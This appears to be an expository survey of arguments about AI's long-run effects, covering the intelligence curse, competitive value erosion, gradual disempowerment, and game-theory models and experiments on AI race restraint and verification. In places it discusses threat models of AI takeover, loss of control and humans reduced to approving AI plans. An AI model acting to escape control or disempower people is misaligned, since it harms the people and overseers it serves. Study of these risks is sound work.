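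Drago and Laine suggest watching the sources of government revenue for an early sign of the curse. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a state that relied on AI companies for revenue nearly as much as oil states rely on oil would be in trouble. Yet by their own figures, Norway, one of the best-governed countries in the world, gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Congo, one of the poorest, gets about a third from mining. The share is therefore not much use as a warning sign unless we also know how well a country's institutions worked beforehand. A reader replying to *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong argued that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. The reader also found it implausible that AI would stop improving just when it could do every job but was not yet dangerous in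 its own right.

If the comparison holds, established democracies have better prospects than autocracies, though how much better is uncertain because AI differs from oil. Unlike oil, AI would not eventually run out or need workers to produce it, so a government funded by AI would have less reason to prepare for a time when it needs its people again.

### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition can also take the world in a direction that almost no one, even among the winners, would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of crops fed more people than an acre of forest, so farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and could win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

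Assadi starts from the premise that competition favours whatever wins, whether or not anyone values it, and identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Separate states could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. It is hard to see what else would work, and none of the three is assured, so nobody should be very confident that humanity will choose its future.

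Suppose someone gives world government a 30% chance, strong coordination a 30% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 30% chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of the three is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. On Assadi's reasoning, the chance that people do not choose their future is at least that high, since they might have one of the three and still not choose it. This holds only if competition is certain to win whenever all three are missing, which Assadi does not insist on. Assadi also does not recommend particular numbers.

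AI would make competition faster and more thorough. Companies could copy digital minds and edit them to work harder or fear failure more, and after enough rounds of this the minds might want things that none of their makers wanted. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* gives a nearer example, in which a military commander faces an enemy whose AI plans faster than any staff officer. The commander has to rely on AI too, and in time does little except click to approve its plans.

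Modern life seems to be evidence against this argument. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without being the most competitive arrangements. Assadi suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure is temporary. People today are rich enough to afford some inefficiency, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate inefficient practices. If growth and invention eventually slowed, the pressure would return. Assadi could be right, but the argument depends on guesses about the economy in the very distant future.

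Assadi defines an evolutionary future only by the absence of choice, so it would not necessarily be bad. Few people in rich countries today would give up farming, for example. Value erosion is the case in which competition permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and Assadi leaves open how likely that is.

### Surviving without flourishing

MacAskill estimates that humanity, if it survives, would achieve less than a tenth of what it could. This is the least intuitive claim in his series. Forethought calculates that raising that share from a tenth to an eighth would do as much good as removing all risk to survival, so it matters a lot whether the estimate is right.

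Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that even a "common-sense utopia" could lose much of the value within reach. In this imagined world, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, without war and with nature restored. Yet they might own digital beings that deserve rights. They might stay in one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with good lives, or let whoever reached the stars first keep them. Such mistakes would be hard for them to notice, just as many people in the past failed to see that slavery was wrong.

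In one argument, the value of a future is the product of many factors, so a low score on any one of them makes the overall value low. A future that scores 80% on each of ten factors scores only about 11% overall. On this view, very few futures are close to the best, and people are unlikely to reach one unless they aim for it.

People might achieve a good future by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet there are many aeroplanes because engineers tried to build them. A good future could come about in a similar way if people come to agree about what is good, or if those who care most about it strike bargains with everyone else. The essay argues that agreement is doubtful. People today agree on health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose, and their aims may diverge much more as they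 pursue them further. MacAskill once put the expected value of a future in which humanity survives below 1% of its potential, later moved close to 10%, and has since settled on 5% to 10%. No new observation caused these changes, so the estimate is clearly uncertain.

Part of the dispute is about values, and more data will not settle that part. Forethought compares the value of futures by asking which gambles we should prefer. In its view, many futures that seem truly wonderful, even if guaranteed, are worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Forethought admits that this is not intuitively obvious. Anyone who would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over this gamble values that utopia at 60% or more of the best future, so the 36-fold difference disappears for them.

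Another objection, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, is that the factors in the product are never negative. But a civilisation that spread suffering through space would be worse than no civilisation, and giving humanity more power could then do harm. The same reply also argues that people probably can't predict the effects of acting now. For example, a space treaty signed today might block a better one written later with AI's help.

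The common-sense utopia in MacAskill's series is not a dystopia by any ordinary standard. His argument is about the gap between a good future and the best one, so it gives little reason to change an estimate of how likely we are to reach a good one.

### Harms that make each other worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how individually familiar dangers could combine into a catastrophe. Its first premise is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. The second is that these harms together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total damage will be enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dictatorship.

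Assessing the dangers of AI separately would miss how one can make another more likely. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Suppose a similar attack closed hospitals during a disease outbreak, when fake announcements had already taught people to ignore official advice. Unemployed people with little trust in the government might then support a leader who promised order and kept the emergency powers.

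Bales assumes that over the coming decades no single party dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues a goal without limit. These assumptions rule out the most dramatic scenarios, which makes it harder to argue that catastrophe is plausible. If it is still plausible, avoiding a robot takeover is not enough to ensure a good outcome.

But Bales tries to show only that this is plausible. The paper deliberately leaves out the good that AI may do, such as by helping people defend computers more than it helps others attack them. Bales compares this to how NASA studies possible failures before a launch, which is reasonable for planning but does not yield a probability. Interactions can also reduce risk, as when a small disaster leads to rules that prevent a larger one.

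### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI that most of these arguments share. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt the product. Adoption, they argue, is the slowest stage, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, courts and regulators have to change how they work. They conclude that the transformation will take decades and that people will have time to adapt. They also argue that control will rest mainly with people and organisations, and that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea.

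They advise making society more resilient and helping useful AI spread. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan writes that, on catastrophic risks, "we have work to do but we're on track".

Some evidence supports them. As *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out, many people predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which has not happened, while the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Radiologists once seemed easy to replace, but the journalist Derek Thompson reports that their employment and wages are still rising. This poor record of prediction should make us wary of any detailed story about how society will break down, and it also makes it harder to prepare for the harms that do arrive.

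Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on adoption rather than invention, so AI's successes in mathematics don't refute their theory. The theory is weakest when applied to AI research itself, because the companies that develop the models can also use them to build the next ones, without waiting for a hospital or a court to adopt them. METR's estimates suggest that AI, unlike electricity, is already speeding up its own development.

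oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, questions the logic instead. It doesn't follow from AI's effects being gradual at first that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. There is a further problem: gradual disempowerment is gradual too. Slow adoption is an answer to people who fear a sudden takeover. Against Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor need people to notice a slow loss of influence and reverse it, and extra time helps only if people use it.

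### Getting by on luck

Some people who take an AI takeover seriously think humanity could avoid one without handling the danger well. They argue that a takeover is a fairly specific event and that nobody has shown it is the default outcome. AI systems about as capable as people may be easy to align with their developers' intentions. If so, reliable systems would greatly outnumber rogue ones, and the reliable ones could look for security flaws, study how to make their successors safe, and help persuade governments if they found clear evidence of danger. Many successful human efforts seemed a mess to those involved, and imperfect safeguards can still prevent some harm.

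This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that doom is certain. Effort is still worthwhile, because small improvements matter most when the outcome could go either way. But the luck concerns only whether AI systems obey. Even if they obey perfectly, a small group could use them to take power, and institutions could gradually stop serving people they no longer need.

### Whether steering changes anything

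Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. A weaker version accepts that society also influences technology but holds that technology has the stronger influence. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, defended a similar view in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They argue that technologies with large advantages get built whatever any one group prefers, so attempts to steer technology make little difference. The founders have a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make it false.

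Assadi would accept much of their reasoning about competition but, unlike them, asks what might suspend it, such as a world government or a firm agreement between rivals. Once a technology exists, people have also had more say in what they do with it than determinism suggests. Jedlička cites the historian Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through.

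Even if powerful AI were certain to arrive, the kind of society that receives it would not be. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil wealth and the same kind of ruler, yet by 2010 a child born in Oman was far more likely to survive childhood. Aaronson and Barak's scenarios Futurama and AI-Dystopia likewise have similar technology but very different outcomes. People can therefore have a great deal of freedom over the consequences of an invention even if the invention itself is inevitable, and most of the difference between a good future and a dystopia lies in those consequences.

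### Coordination that turns into tyranny

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for very strong control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If a black ball were easy enough for a few individuals to use, governments could stop all of them only by watching everyone. Bostrom imagines each person wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while software screens the recordings. States would also need some form of global governance, so that no state could become a refuge.

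Bostrom acknowledges that oppressive rulers could use such a system, and critics consider this a decisive objection. An authority able to find and stop every dangerous project could also find and stop every opposition party, and no outside power could remove it. Assadi warns that attempts to prevent value erosion may raise other risks, and observes that leaders would make the choices under a world government. AI could make those choices permanent. Human rulers die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI system that enforces the law need not age, and engineers could restore its original goals if these began to shift.

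Establishing such an authority would itself be dangerous. Keep The Future Human argues that no existing institution could host the most powerful AI without inviting attack. Rivals would reason that the AI threatened everyone if it was out of control, and threatened them in particular if the institution controlled it.

Forethought found that a surprising number of readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future, because the dictator could use AI to work out what is truly valuable and then pursue it. That would require the dictator to want to know what is valuable and to act on it. Forethought also doubts that people would converge on the same values, even with excellent advice.

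The objection applies most strongly to control over everyone, but coordination can be much narrower. Assadi treats agreement among separate states as an alternative to world government, and states that keep their own armies and courts can leave an agreement that turns out badly. Inspectors can check large data centres without putting cameras in people's homes, though this is enough only while dangerous AI needs large data centres. If someone could build it on a few ordinary computers, the choice would be closer to the one Bostrom describes.

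### Premises that evidence could test

Some of these disagreements could narrow within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how much of the most popular writing and video comes from people. If AI took over many of these roles while governments remained as responsive to voters as before, that would suggest that how well governments serve people depends little on how much they need them.

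If Drago and Laine's theory is right, a state that comes to draw more of its revenue from AI companies should spend less on schools and welfare than a comparable state that still taxes wages. Researchers could test this before full automation, but they would have to account for how democratic each state was to begin with.

The effects on individuals may appear sooner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, and argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the winning teams are those whose members let the AI's values replace their own, important work would already be drifting from what people want while humans still did part of it. If teams that keep their own judgement do just as well, competition is less of a threat than Kulveit and Assadi fear.

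Other premises cannot be settled by measurement. Researchers cannot measure whether a common-sense utopia is worth 10% or 80% of the best possible world. Even a careful finding that humans have little influence would not show that the loss is permanent, because people would find that out only by trying to take their influence back.

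## Models of the AI race and why restraint is hard

Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. Like others who study the AI race, they use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

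### A game for two developers

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose to race or hold back. Each outcome gives a developer a payoff, a single number that covers everything it cares about, including money and safety. If both hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, its haste causes a disaster with probability q, in which case it gets 0. Otherwise it gets 100. The developer that holds back gets 0 either way. If both race, each gets 35 on average. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

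| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A: 60, B: 60 | A: 0, B: 100(1 − q) |
| A races | A: 100(1 − q), B: 0 | A: 35, B: 35 |

If A expects B to race, A should race too, because 35 is better than 0. If A expects B to restrain, A gets 60 by restraining and an expected 100(1 − q) by racing. Racing is better if 100(1 − q) > 60, or q < 0.4.

So when q is below 0.4, A does better by racing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 35, although both could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other and so end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Promising restraint does not help, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

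When q is above 0.4, the game becomes a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone catches nothing. Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium as well, because a developer that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 35. Both developers prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

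How much trust they need depends on the risk. Let t be A's estimate of the chance that B will show restraint. At q = 0.5 a lone racer expects 50, so restraint is worth 60t to A and racing is worth 50t + 35(1 − t). Restraint is better only if 45t > 35, so A has to be at least 78% sure that B will show restraint. At q = 0.8, A has to be at least 47% sure. In reality, the value of the mutual race would probably also fall as the risk rose. If it were only 10 at q = 0.8, A would need to be just 20% sure.

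### Where the threshold lies

A lone racer starts from 60 and could gain 40 or lose 60, so the threshold is 40 ÷ (40 + 60), or 0.4. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the same reasoning with a much worse disaster. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1%. With thresholds this low, mutual restraint could be stable even between governments that think disaster is quite unlikely.

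*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, gives a more general version. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military work. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one will develop AGI first. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first but imposes a risk on both. Suppose its chance rises from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 60 more than coming second. The expected gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the expected harm to each country from the shared risk is less than 18, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, restraint can be stable. Mutual acceleration is stable in either case, because once one country accelerates, both bear the risk anyway,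 and the other improves its chance of being first by accelerating too.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits in the same way, which real countries may not. If the true risk in the game above were 0.5 but A believed it was 0.2, A would race, and B would have to race as well if it knew what A believed. Expert opinion does little to settle the figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, one camp put existential risk above 10% and the other put it below 1%, although that risk isn't quite the same as q.

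### Catching a rival that cheats

If racing is tempting, an agreement can still hold as long as cheats are likely enough to get caught. Suppose q is 0.2, so that a lone racer expects 80. A and B agree to restrain, and a developer that secretly races has a chance d of discovery. If its rival finds out, the rival starts racing too and both end up in the mutual race, worth 35. The expected value of cheating is therefore

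80(1 − d) + 35d = 80 − 45d.

Keeping the agreement is worth 60. Restraint holds if 60 ≥ 80 − 45d, which means d ≥ 20/45, or about 44%. The less dangerous racing seems, the better the detection has to be:

| Chance of disaster (q) | Value of racing undetected | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 70 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 60 | none |

The table shows that inspectors need not catch every cheat, though how they might reach such rates is a practical matter. It also rests on the optimistic assumption that inspectors discover cheating early enough to cancel the cheat's whole advantage.

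Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves a condition for deterring cheating between rivals who play the same game repeatedly, where a cheater keeps what it gained before being caught. Suppose the payoffs above came every year. Cheating would bring a developer an extra 20 in the first year, and discovery would reduce its payoff by 25 in every later year. If the developer values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it values next year's at only 50%, the chance has to be 80%. Below about 44%, even certain detection would fail, because the developer gives too little weight to later losses. Dasdan has not measured how much AI developers value future payoffs or how likely they are to be caught cheating.

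Another reason to be careful with repeated games is that, as Abraham and colleagues point out, AGI arrives only once, and there may be no later rounds in which to punish anyone. In one version of their model, countries stick to one pace until AGI arrives and receive smaller benefits from AI in the meantime. Suppose that, after subtracting the shared risk, accelerating is worth 8 more than restraint in the round when AGI arrives. If each round has a 10% chance of bringing AGI, restraint holds as long as it yields about 0.9 more than accelerating in each earlier round. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 8 more. So if accelerating is worth more in the round when AGI arrives, restraint gets harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, which is probably also when people will most want it.

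Fudenberg and Koh study a slightly different problem, in which each rival needs to notice when the other has stopped. In their model, two firms keep improving a technology, and each improvement raises both profits and the risk of ruin for everyone. A firm that expects its rival to stay where it is should continue only while its profits grow proportionally faster than the risk of ruin accumulates. For example, it should continue if another month would raise profits by 3% with a 2% chance of ruin, but stop once that chance passes 3%. When each firm sees at once what the other does, both stop by that point, because either firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and prefer to stop too.

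If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly, that firm may fall far behind before its rival responds. With a long enough delay, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops, which makes eventual disaster certain. The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm might suspect that its rival would never stop. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either do the same or stop immediately, and if it is high, they very probably stop.

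Faster detection can even do harm if it is still only moderately fast. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Still faster detection removes the problem. This suggests that a deal with one agreed stopping date would be safer than an understanding that each will follow the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact of this kind, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would need confidence that the other was also constrained, but would not need to trust its intentions.

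### Capability, safety and enmity

A real developer can choose how much safety work to skip, not just whether to race or hold back. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and several later models build on theirs. In their model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

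A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to consider whether the second team will cut safety to overtake it. Suppose the leader has a lead of L and a safety level of s, and the enmity is e. The second team's expected payoff is (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. To win instead, it has to cut its own safety level to just below s − L, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − L. It has no incentive to do this if s − L ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of L/e, or 1 if L/e is more than 1.

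With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of a disaster drops to 40%, even though no team has become better at making AI safe. If the top two teams are tied, the leader takes no precautions, no matter how small the enmity is.

The number of teams and what they know also affect the danger. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to teams with capabilities from 0 to 2 and an enmity of 1.

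| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race in this model is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they have less reason to think that cutting corners will put them ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With capabilities from 0 to 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

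Public information can also be safer than private information if enmity is low. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects, because enmity is easier to change than how much capability matters. The advice about information is harder to use, because keeping capabilities secret might make a close race safer but, as they note, can also undermine the trust an agreement needs.

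### Luck in the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a quantity called decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.1 after its safety choice has a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50.

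They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. They also find that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they happen to be far apart, but cut safety drastically to get ahead if they happen to be close. In their main example, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous if decisiveness is above about 6 and safer otherwise.

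The missile race of the late 1950s, one of the cases Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their model, is a good example of a state racing to overcome a lead that did not exist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, but did not show that it was true. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The United States still went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to show how the model works, so the cases don't test it.

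Decisiveness may change over the course of an AI race. With recursive self-improvement, a small lead could grow quickly, and luck would matter less. Secrecy would then be the better policy in the model, just when outsiders most wanted to know what the developers had built.

### Many players and unequal ones

Dasdan offers a checklist for deciding whether a situation with any number of parties is what the paper calls a structural tragedy:

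1. Several parties decide independently, and none of them can solve the problem alone.
2. Each can either hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays more whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if nobody did.
5. Enforcement is difficult, for example because no authority stands above the parties or nobody can monitor them reliably.

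In a game played once, the third and fourth conditions are enough to make universal racing the only equilibrium. Computer-checked proofs confirm this, but they can't establish that AI meets the conditions. In the game for two developers, the third condition holds only if the risk q is below 0.4, so anyone who thinks it is higher can accept the theorem and deny that it applies. Dasdan also corrected an earlier claim to have proved that the bad outcome persists over time, and now presents this only as a hypothesis. Dasdan scores AI as a worse tragedy than climate change or nuclear weapons, but the scores are based on personal judgment.

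Restraint is harder in larger groups for two reasons. First, each member bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. Suppose cutting corners gains a developer 20 and does 100 of damage, which all developers share equally. With two developers, the one that cuts corners bears 50 of the damage and ends up worse off. With ten, it bears only 10 and comes out ahead. This does not apply to a disaster that kills everyone, because each developer suffers the full harm however many there are. Second, each developer has to trust all of its rivals. At q = 0.5, A had to be 78% sure that its rival would restrain. If A is 90% sure of each of three rivals, and their choices are independent, it is only 73% sure that all three will restrain. That is below 78%, so A should race if one defector is enough to start the race.

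*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift them from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would still face the danger from its rivals' AGI but earn nothing. Merging firms can improve the outcome in some versions of the model, but real mergers would also concentrate power, which is one of the dystopias people want to avoid.

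*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three sources of pressure to race: impatience, the danger that each developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement among all developers could end the contest, but it would not make them give full weight to a danger that mostly threatens people outside the industry.

Most of these models also treat the players as equals, although one is usually ahead. If the leader's advantage is large, the laggard may see a pause as agreeing to lose. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to hold China back to encourage a mutual deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a pause is rational for both sides in more cases when winning is worth less,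 because losing is then easier to accept.

A leader in the AI race could persuade a laggard not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology by giving it other technical discoveries in return, as in *The IAEA Solution*. This bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

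### Restraint between the United States and China

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argued in November that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each of the two states. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had reached a similar conclusion by taking the argument for racing and turning it against itself. A state has a reason to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, only if the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage. But if that is true:

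- Rival states have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, since it could disable their nuclear deterrent.
- The AI would have to improve extremely fast to give such an advantage, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts and parliament, so a democracy might win the race and stop being a democracy.

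Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but its text describes this game.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11% sure that the other will, since 10t > 2t + (1 − t) when t > 1/9. This is why they say verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In the game for two developers, a developer had to be 78% sure at q = 0.5, so the low threshold here depends on how little a lone racer gets.

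A state might race to build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, a government that puts national survival first would build it. A treaty that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% could reverse that decision, even if superintelligence were no safer.

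The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls this position the "suicide region", where Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success even more. It treats the region as a trap, whereas Katzke and Futerman think verification could get both states out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that those who ignore safety may win the race, which weakens the argument that the danger of AI is a reason for the more careful side to hurry and get there first. A race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

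### Doubts about the game itself

All these results depend on assumed payoffs. Changing the value of a mutual race from 35 to 65 in the two-developer game produces a deadlock, in which both developers prefer racing to mutual restraint. Neither would then want an agreement, even a perfectly enforced one. Some opponents of a pause seem to see AI in roughly this way. The American Enterprise Institute, which *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes, objected that a moratorium would hold back new inventions, give officials more power and greatly benefit China. A mutual pause would answer much of the last objection, which is about stopping alone, but the other two would apply even if China stopped as well.

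Other critics doubt that the prize is worth having. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player, and that people who behave as if they were in a race may be wrong about what they will win. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. If these critics are right, better information could achieve much of what a treaty would, because a country that accepted their argument could slow down without first having to trust China. But it is difficult for a country to stop believing in the prize while every rival is spending heavily to win it.

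*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may release AI too early to gain an advantage, but may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' mistakes. Race models leave out this incentive to wait by assuming that the first to arrive takes most of the reward.

The models also assume that each company or state acts as a single decision-maker. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. Staff, executives and investors in the same company may therefore have different payoffs. A reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that rapid progress could decide whether a leader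 dies of old age or lives almost forever, so a leader might accept a risk that would be foolish for the country.

Disagreement within a country or developer can weaken or strengthen an agreement. A president may sign a treaty that a military agency then evades, but an engineer who disagrees with the agency may report the evasion. In the two-developer game, a few such engineers could raise the chance of detection above 44%.

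## Experiments and exercises on cooperation under threat

Game theory can identify when restraint would be stable, but in a stag hunt racing is stable too, and mathematics alone can't settle which outcome real people will reach. Economists and psychologists have studied this by paying volunteers to play games in which a group must give up money to avert a shared loss. They designed most of these games with climate change in mind, so the results apply to AI only where the two problems have the same structure. Other researchers have put officials and AI experts through simulated AI crises, which are closer to the subject but much less controlled.

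### Paying to avert a known danger

Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard game in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). It works like this:

1. Six students, who don't know who the others are, each start with €40.
2. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and then sees what the others gave.
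3. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left, and the experimenters spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change.
4. If the fund falls short, the players lose their remaining money with a probability they have known from the start, which is 90%, 50% or 10%.

An equal share of the target is €2 a round, which leaves a player with €20. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

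| Chance of losing the money if the target is missed | What a player keeps on average if nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10%, missing the target made financial sense, because a player who gave nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 after paying a fair share. At 50%, giving nothing and paying a fair share were worth the same on average. It is more troubling that half the groups facing a 90% risk missed the target, most of them narrowly. Each member could see how the fund was growing and would have been about €16 better off on average if everyone paid than if nobody did.

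How people respond to a risk depends on how bad the loss would be compared with what they must give up to avoid it. The students could lose €40 at most, so the bottom row doesn't predict how people will treat a 10% risk from AI. But the table does separate two reasons for failure that look the same from outside. Some AI developers may race because they think the danger is too small to justify slowing down, like the students in the 10% groups. Others may think the danger is worth averting and still fail to organise themselves, like half of the 90% groups. An agreement could help the second kind of developer, but the first would have no reason to sign one.

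The game is also more forgiving than an AI race might be. A generous player can give €4 a round and make up for someone who gives nothing, but if one developer builds a system that nobody can control, its rivals' extra caution may not make up for it. So the success rates in these experiments are probably too high as estimates for a technology that could let a single defector cause a disaster.

### Not knowing where the danger line is

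The students in that game knew that €120 would keep them safe. Nobody knows how capable AI can become before people lose control of it, or how much damage would follow. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately. Not knowing how large the loss would be made little difference to how well groups cooperated, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much they had to give to prevent it.

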